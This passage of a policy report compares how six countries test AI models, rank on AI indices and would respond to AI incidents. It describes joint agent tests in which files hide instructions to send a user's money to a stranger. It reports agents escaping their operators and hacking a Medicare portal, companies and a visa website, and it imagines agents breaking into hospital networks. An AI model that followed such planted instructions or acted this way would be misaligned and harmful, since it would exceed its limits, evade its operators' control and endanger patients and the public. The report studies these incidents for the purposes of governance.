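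The network has published mainly on a narrower subject, how to test models. One joint exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. In the next exercise, which tested AI agents in July 2025, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

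Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the fraud and leakage tests worked.

1. The testers collected 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from existing public tests, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.
2. They wrote imitation tools, such as a pretend messaging service, so that an agent could misbehave without hurting anyone.
3. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean.
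4. They gave the tasks to two models, a large closed one and a smaller one with open weights.
5. Two other models judged whether each agent had acted safely, and people then checked the results.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an otherwise harmless file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind involved no attacker, such as when a user asked the agent to post several messages, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask what to do. Refusing the whole job counted as a failure, so a model could not score well by refusing everything.

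The testers calculated a pass rate, the share of tasks that people judged the agent to have handled safely, and a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a person and a judging model disagreed. The discrepancy rate matters because institutes cannot pay people to read every answer. If judging models often misjudge answers in Telugu, a government that relies on them may approve an unsafe product.

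The institutes learned more from the exercise about testing than about particular models. Seah and colleagues state that model performance was not the primary focus, and they identify the models only by letter, so a ministry could not use the results to choose between products. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that agents in the exercise had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and that people and automated judges could disagree about the same task. The two institutes then ran a joint test of data leaks during routine work.

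The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in either the language or the agent exercises. In December 2025 the American testing centre hosted the members in San Diego. The group then dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the American centre's parent agency, said the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Government bodies normally promote national interests, but doing so here could make agreement harder on anything that burdens American developers.

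The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It covers automated tests, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Shared testing methods make it easier for a Canadian official, for example, to interpret a British institute's results.

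That July, twenty months after the network was founded, its members were still discussing open questions about testing agents. OpenAI disclosed the same month that its own agents had escaped. At the British institute's estimated rate, the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete would have become 16 times longer over those twenty months. Neither the joint tests nor the guidance gives members access to models that developers have declined to share with them.

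### What the copies left out

In 2000, the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh described three ways a borrowed policy can fail. In uninformed transfer, the borrowing government knows too little about how the policy works in its home country. In incomplete transfer, it leaves out something that made the original succeed. In inappropriate transfer, it overlooks differences between the two countries' economies, politics or aims. One of their examples was Britain's Child Support Agency, which drew on American schemes for collecting maintenance from absent parents and became notorious for errors and delays.

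The first countries to copy the British institute had little choice but to do so without knowing how well it worked. The United States announced its own institute during the week of the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed three months later. The British institute had barely begun to publish test results, so both countries could learn from little except its plan. Canada, South Korea and France had more evidence, because by the time they founded their institutes it was clear that some developers had not given British testers the early access they expected.

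Incomplete copying of the British institute explains more of the differences. The institute had a large budget from the start, freedom to pay for scarce experts, early access to models, and close links with ministers and security agencies. Most copies adopted its name and general purpose but lacked at least one of these advantages. The American and Canadian bodies got relatively little money, and France created no new organisation.

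Early access is the hardest feature to copy, since a developer has to grant it to each institute separately. Every additional tester takes up the company's time before a launch and adds to the risk of a leak. Britain had the advantage of asking first and could offer help from its intelligence agencies. A tenth institute asking for the same model has less to offer. The EU avoided this problem by giving the AI Office a legal right to access, which improves on the British arrangement.

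The United States is the clearest case of a country adopting a policy that suited another country's circumstances but not its own. Voluntary testing suited Britain partly because most of the companies it wanted to examine were foreign. The United States adopted much the same arrangement even though most of the companies it wanted to examine were American.

Other countries did better by departing from the British approach. Singapore's institute focuses on Asian languages and agents that businesses already use, and Kenya contributed its own fraud tasks to the joint exercise. A country with a few specialists gains more from work like this than from repeating British tests of the same frontier model.

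Dolowitz and Marsh's scheme is less useful when the original policy is itself flawed. An exact copy of the British institute, for example, would also lack legal powers. A government considering an institute could therefore decide which functions it needs at home and obtain the rest through agreements with other countries. Canada did this in part through its October 2026 agreement with Britain, which costs much less than a second full testing laboratory but leaves Canada dependent on British access.

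## What country rankings measure and whether they predict performance

Most country rankings for AI are composite indices, which combine many indicators into one score. A country's position often differs from one index to another. China scores lowest of the six countries on the International Monetary Fund's index, but comes third in the world on an index of AI safety. Most of the indicators describe general economic conditions or record whether a law, strategy or institute exists. Readers can learn very little from them about how a government would handle an AI emergency. The best evidence on whether preparedness scores predict performance comes from Covid-19. A ranking published just before the pandemic put the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

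### How to build a composite index

The makers of an index choose indicators, put them on one scale, give each a weight and add them up. A common way to put them on one scale is:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

On each indicator, the best country gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose an index has two indicators. Broadband subscriptions per 100 people range from 0 to 50 across countries, and the number of government staff who can test AI models ranges from 0 to 100. An invented country, Arvia, has 45 subscriptions and 20 testers, so its scaled values are 0.9 and 0.2. Another, Belmora, has 25 subscriptions and 60 testers, so its values are 0.5 and 0.6.

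| Weight on broadband / testers | Arvia | Belmora | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.69 | 0.53 | Arvia |
| 50% / 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
| 30% / 70% | 0.41 | 0.57 | Belmora |

The order of the countries depends on how much weight the ranking's makers give broadband. With the first set of weights, Arvia would still lead even if it dismissed all its testers, because broadband alone contributes 0.63 to its score.

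Adding countries can also change the order. If an added country had 90 subscriptions per 100 people, Arvia's broadband value would fall to 0.50 and Belmora's to 0.28. With equal weights, Belmora would then lead Arvia by 0.44 to 0.35, even though neither country had changed.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises ranking makers to start with a coherent theory of what they are measuring, select data carefully, and check whether reasonable changes in method alter the results. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford University's AI ranking, cites this guidance.

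### What goes into the four indices

| Index | Maker | Coverage | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 174 economies, 2023 | Readiness to adopt AI |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights, a British consultancy | 195 countries, 69 indicators | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Chinese research institutes led by Yi Zeng | 40 countries, 43 indicators | AI governance |
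| Global Index for AI Safety, February 2025 | The same team | 40 countries, 12 dimensions | Readiness for AI safety challenges |

The method note for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* lists 29 indicators in four groups: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Many are general measures of development, such as tariffs, telephone lines and the reliability of the post. The IMF averages the indicators in each group and then averages the groups, so indicators in smaller groups count for more. Internet use, one of ten infrastructure indicators, makes up 2.5% of the total, while each of the two regulation indicators makes up 12.5%. One of those two measures opinions on how well the law adapts to digital business, the other combines ratings of government effectiveness and of citizens' political voice, and neither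 measures whether a country has an AI law.

The IMF warns that several indicators in its AI Preparedness Index rest on perceptions and advises against using the index to rank countries, but people still do. INDIAai's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* ranked India 72nd and China 31st. Taiwan, despite its central role in chipmaking, has no score because the IMF did not have enough data on its digital infrastructure.

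The Oxford Insights index used to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) broadened its subject and sorted its indicators into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. China rose from 23rd to 8th, but the rise does not measure a year's progress because the index's subject and indicators changed.

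In January 2026 Oxford Insights also had to replace its December 2025 ranking because scores and ranks were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported that the country rose seven places to 49th in the original ranking. The correction moved it up six more places to 43rd, almost as many as the year's reported improvement.

The AGILE Index is based on the principle that a country's AI governance should keep pace with its AI development. However, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the total score as an average of four pillars: development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. A high development score can therefore offset a low score for governance instruments, so the total can hide the mismatch the index is supposed to reveal.

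Many of AGILE's policy indicators are yes-or-no questions. A country gets 100 points for having a national AI strategy and another 100 if the strategy mentions training. The "effectiveness" pillar includes school mathematics results, public opinion of AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of research papers, but no direct test of whether the rules work. A country also loses points for recorded AI incidents, so a government that helps conceal accidents can score better than one that reports them.

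The team's safety index, *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), has six pillars: cybersecurity and incidents, safety institutes, laws and policies, research, international participation, and planning against existential risk. A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's city government funded both indices. That is a reason to check how they treat China, although the safety index ranked the United States first.

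### How the six countries score

The AGILE scores below come from *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which covered 14 countries. The next column shows how the 2025 edition grouped countries by their pillar scores.

| Country | IMF score, 2023 (0–1) | Oxford Insights rank, 2025 | AGILE score, 2024 (0–100) | AGILE group, 2025 | AI safety score, 2025 (0–100) and rank |
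|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.771 | 1 | 72.3 | All-round leader | 76.0 (1st) |
| United Kingdom | 0.731 | 3 | 61.4 | All-round leader | 74.6 (2nd) |
| China | 0.635 | 8 | 68.5 | All-round leader | 72.7 (3rd) |
| Singapore | 0.801 | 7 | 66.4 | All-round leader | 65.1 (6th) |
| Canada | 0.713 | 12 | 64.9 | Governance overachiever | 60.1 (7th) |
| France | 0.698 | 2 | 55.3 | Governance overachiever | 54.5 (8th) |

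China's third place in the last column is for its overall safety score, not for one pillar. Its low IMF score comes largely from the regulation and ethics group. Khan Global Studies, an Indian exam-preparation company, lists the IMF scores for four groups, each worth up to 0.25. China gets 0.15 for regulation and ethics and the United States gets 0.22, which accounts for about half the gap between their overall scores. China is slightly ahead of the United States on digital infrastructure. The list is not fully reliable, since Singapore's four scores add up to 0.73 instead of its overall 0.80. But China's low regulation score fits the IMF's method, which counts citizens' political voice, and a one-party state will score badly on that however many AI rules it writes.

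China has a lot of what the safety index measures. It produced 28.8% of the AI safety papers from the 40 countries, slightly more than the United States, and it has a network of safety institutes, a cybersecurity law and a national safety framework. Political voice, which the IMF index measures, could still matter for safety, as the reprimand of the doctor Li Wenliang in Wuhan suggests. Neither index measures whether China would stop a dangerous model.

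China's place in the Oxford Insights ranking depends partly on how the index weights its six pillars. A simple average of the published pillar scores would put China 12th and raise Denmark from 11th to 5th. The index evidently gives more weight to areas where China is stronger, probably infrastructure and the AI industry. Iida and colleagues think China's position still understates its abilities because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

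In the 2025 AGILE Index, China overtook the United States among the 14 countries that were also ranked the year before. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. That explanation is doubtful because legislation is only one of seven equally weighted dimensions in one of four equally weighted pillars. Losing every point for legislation would lower a country's score by 100 / (7 × 4) = 3.6 points, which is less than the United States' previous lead of 3.8. Much of the change probably came from revisions to the index. The team added indicators on public attitudes to AI, which are unusually favourable in China, and the move from 14 countries to 40 changed the averages used to scale the data.

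France's results vary even more. Oxford Insights gives it 97.18 out of 100 for public sector adoption, the third-highest score in the world. Weeks later, ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) ranked France last for the use of AI in public services. Min (2026) reported that nearly half of French public servants had never used AI at work. Google sponsored the ITIF index and sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in showing that they use too little. But both results can be right, because Oxford Insights looks at digital policy and online government services, while the ITIF index looks at how public servants use AI day to day. A minister who saw only the first score might conclude that France had little left to do.

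### Points for laws and institutes

The safety index lists the laws and institutions behind its scores, so readers can check them. For France, it lists no AI safety law, although the European Union's AI Act had been in force for six months. The same team's AGILE Index gives EU members full marks for that Act. For Canada, the safety index lists Bill C-26, a cybersecurity bill that had died a month earlier when Parliament was prorogued. For the United States, it lists a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

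The list of safety institutions has similar problems. The French entry is an agreement between two existing bodies to set up an evaluation programme. Argentina's is a security ministry unit that uses AI to prevent and investigate crime and does not test whether AI models are safe.

The pillar on existential risk comes closest to measuring preparation for an AI catastrophe. Government planning makes up 60% of its score, and the team recorded such planning as absent in all 40 countries. The other 40% depends on grades for AI companies, and Google DeepMind counts as British. If the six pillars have equal weight, as AGILE's four do, a country could score zero on this pillar and still get 83 out of 100 overall.

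### What the indices cover of the five questions

The table sets the five questions from the case studies against what the indices record.

| Question | What the indices record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How does the government learn what the strongest models can do? | Whether a safety institute exists | Access before release, staff, and ability to check a developer's claims |
| What can it require of developers? | Whether AI laws exist or are in draft | Reach over frontier developers, and enforcement |
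| What would it do in an AI emergency? | General cybersecurity and broad planning for new risks | A lead agency, usable powers and rehearsals |
| How does it help people adjust? | Retraining policies, social protection, mentions of training | Whether help reaches displaced workers in time |
| What does it depend on from abroad? | Computing capacity, trade and investment | Whether a foreign government or supplier could cut off access |

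The third question has the weakest coverage. On Oxford Insights' resilience pillar, which includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security, France scores 88.6, Britain 83.3 and Canada 67.6. But much of the evidence Iida and colleagues describe consists of plans. In their chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, for example, they count 13 countries that promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks and four that have a detailed method for assessing them.

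The indices cover workers in more detail. The IMF's includes retraining policies and the share of people with social protection. Countries that are ready for AI may need such protection most. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging ones. AGILE's question about whether a strategy mentions training is much less useful. France and Singapore could both get full marks on it, although France had paid out less than a quarter of its planned money for future skills by mid-2025 and Singapore has run a national retraining system for a decade.

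The IMF's method gives countries higher scores for low tariffs and free movement of capital because these make AI easier to obtain, but they can also make a country more dependent on foreign models.

Newer indices have not filled these gaps. The OECD (2026) introduced an index in February to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments follow its AI principles. According to Tran, who compared the index's results for 38 countries, the United States scored 0.87 for its policy environment and France 0.71, although France, unlike the United States, is subject to a law that lets officials demand access to frontier models. Tran also found that indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank largely do not measure whether a government can correct a bad decision or stop using a supplier.

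### How a pandemic ranking performed

Covid-19 tested the Global Health Security Index on a scale that no AI ranking has yet faced. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the index in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases. They scored 195 countries on 140 questions about their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their wider risks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Canada was 5th, France 11th, Singapore 24th and China 51st.

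By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded about 2,500 Covid deaths per million people, while New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had recorded about ten. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared the scores of 36 OECD countries with their early results, including cases, deaths and tests, and found that the index did not predict performance. Some other early studies found that higher-scoring countries had more recorded deaths.

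Comparisons between countries' scores and their Covid deaths can mislead. Rich countries tend to score well, but they have older populations, and Covid killed far more old people than young ones. They also test more and keep better death records, so they miss fewer Covid deaths.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both. They replaced official Covid deaths with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country.

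Suppose two countries each have a million people, and a fifth of the people in the older country are over 65, compared with a twentieth in the younger one. If the reference death rates are 0.2 per 1,000 for those under 65 and 10 per 1,000 for those over 65, the expected deaths are 160 + 2,000 = 2,160 in the older country and 190 + 500 = 690 in the younger one. If 1,800 people actually die in the older country and 1,000 in the younger one, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.83 in the older country and 1.45 in the younger one. The older country therefore did better for its age structure, even though more people died there.

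With this adjustment, and allowing for income, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The result supports the index only weakly, because it depended on one set of excess-death estimates and did not hold with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had also helped make the index.

In another large study, covering 177 countries up to September 2021, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) reached a different conclusion. They estimated infections, including those that tests had missed, and adjusted death rates among infected people for age and other factors. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or adjusted death rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, perhaps because more people followed public health advice.

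Preparedness probably helps on average but does little to predict how a particular country will perform. The United States had excellent laboratories and scientists, but a score for those could not predict how its leaders would use them or whether the public would cooperate. The 2021 edition of the index seems to reflect part of this problem. It again ranked the United States first overall but gave it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government.

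AI rankings deserve less confidence than the health index, which, unlike the IMF's index, at least included direct questions about emergency plans and exercises. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a small early test of the AI rankings. Britain ranked second in the AI safety index, but that autumn its officials were still working out how the state should respond to an escaped agent.

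### Why Britain planned for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined why Britain had done so badly. Its first report, in July 2024, found that the country had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, though many people at home and abroad had believed it was among the best prepared in the world.

The problem began with how officials assessed risk. They relied on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for a pandemic, based on a new strain of flu, and assumed they could adapt their plans to other diseases. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was largely based on the assumption that infection would be widespread, and it focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Officials therefore gave too little thought to preventing the spread through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, or to how a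 lockdown would affect schools and the economy. The government abandoned the strategy when Covid arrived.

In 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and found that the country needed better plans for contact tracing and quarantine, but the government did not do enough in response. The inquiry also found that too many bodies shared responsibility, and that scientific advisers answered narrow questions from ministers and had too little freedom to challenge the assumptions behind those questions.

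Hallett recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios, bring in outsiders to challenge their plans, and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings. She also recommended an independent statutory body to advise the government and check its preparations. The makers of AI indices could similarly ask when a government last rehearsed the escape of an AI agent, whether it published what went wrong, and whether it has since fixed the problems. Those questions are harder to answer than whether a strategy exists, but a government could not score well on them just by publishing a document.

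## The six countries compared, and the limits of the comparison

A single score would hide which preparations a country has made, so the table below shows the five questions separately. "In force" means a law or programme already operates, "voluntary" means it depends on someone's consent, "announced" means a government has promised it, and "unknown" means the public record is not enough to tell.

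| Country | How it learns what models can do | What it can require of developers | What it would do in an AI emergency | How it helps workers adjust | How it reduces foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute tests models, often before release (voluntary) | Access to models (voluntary) | Specialist team for agent incidents (announced) | Training in AI tools (in force) | Fund for British AI companies (in force) |
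| United States | Federal testing before release (voluntary); its detailed terms (unknown) | Safety plans and incident reports under state law (in force) | Process for reporting incidents (announced); who could order a shutdown (unknown) | Research and rapid retraining (announced) | Subsidies for domestic chip factories (in force) |
| Canada | Information from Britain and other partners (voluntary) | Code on generative AI (voluntary) | Lead agency (unknown) | Tracking of job effects (announced) | Compute fund (in force); stake in Cohere (announced) |
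| France | EU AI Office can demand access (in force) | Risk reduction, incident reports or withdrawal, through the EU (in force) | Prime minister's orders to vital services (in force) | Training for 15 million professionals by 2030 (announced) | French AI tools for civil servants (in force) |
| China | Content tests before launch (in force); official tests for dangerous abilities (unknown) | Registration before public launch (in force) | Orders to network operators (in force); AI exercises (unknown) | Monitoring of displacement (announced) | State money and orders for Chinese chips (in force) |
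| Singapore | Tests of agents and applications (voluntary); early access to frontier models (unknown) | Guidance on AI agents (voluntary) | Minister's cyber emergency orders (in force); AI-specific plan (unknown) | Training credits and allowances (in force) | Fallback if foreign suppliers withdraw (unknown) |

No government in the table has published a rehearsed plan for an escaped AI agent. All six depend on other countries for chips, models or both.

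The six countries differ most in whether the people who understand a model can act on what they find. British testers have no power to do so, while France can rely on EU officials who do. China can block a public launch, though mainly over content. The United States has largely left legislation to its states. Canada and Singapore have neither regular early access to frontier models nor laws aimed at the companies that build them.

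The table leaves out general policies that may matter more than AI ones. French unemployment insurance, for example, wasn't designed for AI, but it can replace more than half of a worker's pay for a year or longer. That is more generous than Singapore's job-seeker scheme, even though Singapore looks strongest on help for workers because it pays people to retrain.

### Escaped agents in six health systems

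Suppose a developer based outside the six countries finds on a Friday evening that AI agents it was testing have reached the internet. The agents have broken into hospital networks in all six countries and are running their own tasks there, so the systems for appointments and laboratory results are failing. The company sells its models in Europe and North America.

A government can respond properly only if the same officials receive reports from both the hospitals and the developer. The hospitals' engineers can see the failures but not the cause, and the developer's staff, who know the cause, may not know which hospitals the agents have reached.

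The closest real case happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Officials noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told the public that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

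The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and officials took another nine to pass it on. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to report the breach. In the invented case, the hospitals would notice the problem sooner because their machines would be failing.

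In the United Kingdom, an English hospital trust would have up to 72 hours to report the disruption under rules from 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten that to 24 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre could help the hospital, and the developer might call the AI Security Institute, but no British law would require it to. Ministers could issue emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a power they did not use even during the pandemic. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised Parliament a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. This capability is still being prepared, and it is unclear who would lead the response until it is ready.

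The United States changed its position in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the force called disclosure an obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

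California's law might add a firmer deadline. State officials said OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But a hospital failure that put patients in imminent danger could well exceed that threshold, and the developer would then have 24 hours to report it. California may not be able to enforce this against a company with no American office. The FBI would investigate and the Department of Homeland Security would help the hospitals, but nobody has clear authority to make the developer shut its agents down. The president could threaten to cut the company off from American chips and customers.

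Canada's provinces run its hospitals, so the first report would probably go to provincial officials, under rules that vary by province. The federal cyber centre could advise. The developer would not have to warn the federal government, but the British government might do so under the October agreement between the two countries. The federal cabinet could invoke the Emergencies Act, and courts could order a data centre in Canada to disconnect the agents. No published plan names the federal agency that would lead the response.

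Since 2017, French hospitals have had to report serious computer incidents to the health authorities without delay. The prime minister could order operators of vital services to protect their networks. An AI model's developer would report to the EU's AI Office, and signatories to the code of practice have two days to report when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It is unknown how quickly the AI Office would alert the French government.

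The EU duty is also less certain than it looks. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that the attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may not. Hospital failures would fit the definition better because it includes disruption of critical infrastructure.

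A Chinese hospital would have an hour to report a serious attack if officials class it as critical infrastructure, and probably four hours if they do not. The authorities could then order networks offline. But a developer that sells nothing in China may have no official to call there, and it might hesitate to describe its agents to a rival state. It is unknown whether any working channel exists between foreign developers and Chinese emergency officials.

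In Singapore, a hospital whose systems count as critical infrastructure would have two hours to alert the Cyber Security Agency. A minister could then order emergency measures. The government would still depend on the developer or another country to learn that the attacker was an AI agent. It has not said whether its AI safety institute would have a role in the response.

Officials in China and Singapore would therefore probably hear from the hospitals first. Of the six countries, only France has a clear legal route, through the EU, to require a report from the foreign developer. None of the six governments could directly switch off machines in the developer's own country.

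The two reports could also end up in different offices. Hoefer describes American guidance from October that distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer or its data is the target, from a "control incident", in which an AI agent is the source because it broke its operator's limits without being instructed to. The invented case is both, so a hospital would report a cybersecurity incident and the developer would report a control incident. A government that handled the reports separately could lose hours before anyone connected them.

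### Could anyone change course?

Disconnecting a hospital's network helps only if the staff can treat patients without it. Tran's review of 72 sources on the United States, China and France focuses on problems like this. Its two main ideas are "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence of a fault can reach someone with the power to correct it, and "retained option value", which means that a workable alternative still exists after an institution commits to a technology.

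Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. In the other, changing suppliers would be easy, but nobody is required to consider complaints. Both hospitals are stuck with the system they have, and buying more chips would not help either of them.

The review finds that, in all three countries, researchers have documented resources, laws and official mandates much better than cases in which a warning led a responsible official to change a decision. Such cases may have gone undocumented because institutions can correct mistakes without publishing the details. The review also lacks a complete record of how Tran selected its sources. Its finding is therefore more useful for deciding what researchers should look for than for judging the three governments.

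### Seven limits of the comparison

A government's power over a developer depends on where the developer is based. If the invented company moved to San Francisco, American officials could use export controls and federal contracts as leverage, as they did with Anthropic. Canada could gain very little from the move. With the same officials and laws, Canada would look much stronger if OpenAI were based in Toronto, so the comparison partly measures where companies are based.

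Published strategies can differ greatly from practice. France's AI strategy included money for testing models, but the government had committed none of it by mid-2025. A reader of the strategy alone would have concluded that France had a well-funded testing programme.

Some of the most important arrangements are secret. American officials had still not published the terms of their testing framework in mid-October, and the Chinese internet regulator does not publish its reasons for rejecting AI services. The table lists American testing as voluntary, following the executive order, but companies may be under more pressure than that label suggests.

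Advisers also choose examples that are easy to find. Britain and Singapore are popular models because they publish a lot in English and host international meetings. The six cases here do not include South Korea, whose general AI law took effect in January 2026, or Japan, where a 2025 law lets the government request information and publicly name companies that do not comply, but not fine them. Incidents are also easy to miss when companies do not disclose them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, but Fischer and Presta report that Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until a newspaper asked.

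Countries differ in many ways at once, so six cases cannot show which difference produced a result. If Canada copied Singapore's training credits and got worse results, the cause could be its size, its provinces, its weaker ties between government and unions, or the design of the Canadian courses.

No country's preparations have yet been tested by the kind of event they are meant for. The agents that escaped in 2026 did limited damage, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The French prime minister's powers over vital services, for example, predate autonomous AI agents. They may work well against agents that spread across several countries in a night, but they have never been used in such a case.

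A comparison can also become outdated within months. If this one had been completed on 30 September, it would have recorded no general federal demand that American developers disclose AI incidents. By mid-October the White House had made that demand, and three federal agencies had published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Illinois has also joined California and New York in requiring incident reports, under a law that takes effect in January 2027.

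### Scoring the policy, not the country

Prabhakar and colleagues tried to address several of these problems in an August 2026 framework for comparing AI regulation. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

1. They fix a cutoff date and list every official law, strategy, budget and guideline that counts. This stops them from adding a flattering document after seeing a poor result.
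2. They record the country's chips, wealth and skilled workers as background. These add nothing to the score, so a rich country cannot earn points merely for having a large AI industry.
3. They score the policies on detailed questions grouped under 25 criteria and five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. A score of 1 means that a thorough search found no provision, and 5 means a fully specified one. Each score must cite the text that supports it.
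4. They mark a question "not scorable" if the available evidence cannot settle it.
5. They average the scores, giving each category 20% of the total and dividing that equally among its criteria.

The framework separates the detail of a policy from its legal force. On legal force, the EU and South Korean AI laws would each get 5, while Singapore's governance framework would get 2 because companies can ignore it. Singapore's framework could still score higher than either law on detail, for explaining what a company should do. These scores are illustrations, as Prabhakar and colleagues have not published complete scores for any country.

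The default weights give some odd results. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up 20% / 6 = 3.3% of the total score, while public trust, one of five in its category, makes up 4%. A country that moved from 1 to 5 on enforceability would gain only 4 × 0.033 = 0.13 points overall. Evaluators can choose other weights if they declare them in advance, and the paper advises readers to look at the category results first.

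Secrecy can also raise a score. Suppose a category had three equally weighted questions on which a country deserved 4, 4 and 1, for an average of 3. If the government kept secret the document needed to answer the third question, evaluators would have to leave that question out, and the average would rise to 4. They would also report that they had scored only two of the three questions, but a headline ranking could easily omit that.

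The most serious objection is that the framework grades documents, so a high score shows only that a government has written a good plan. A carefully drafted law that nobody enforces could score higher than an informal arrangement that works. Britain would probably lose points because its testers rely on agreements and personal contacts, although those contacts might bring the first warning in the hospital case. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend later studies that compare policy scores with enforcement and incident records.

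### Is the government itself bound by law?

An essay in Just Security argues that how a government uses its power over AI matters more than where it falls on the usual scale from heavy regulation in Europe to light regulation in the United States. A government bound by law acts through public rules set in advance, and people can challenge its decisions. When a government has wide discretion, it decides case by case, and a company may learn the rule only when officials apply it.

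By this test the United States no longer looks lightly regulated. When Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and moved to label it a supply-chain risk. It needed no AI statute to do this. Just Security places the United States at the discretionary end of its scale and the EU at the rule-bound end. Canada is also at the rule-bound end because its federal departments must follow published procedures when they automate decisions about people. Japan is between the two ends because it relies mainly on administrative guidance.

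The essay connects this to extreme risks. Companies and governments in a race have strong reasons to relax their precautions, and they can most easily abandon voluntary or discretionary ones when the stakes are highest. Public rules with independent enforcement are harder to drop. The essay's longer-term aim is a treaty, and it argues that countries could build one more easily on legal rules than on executive decisions.

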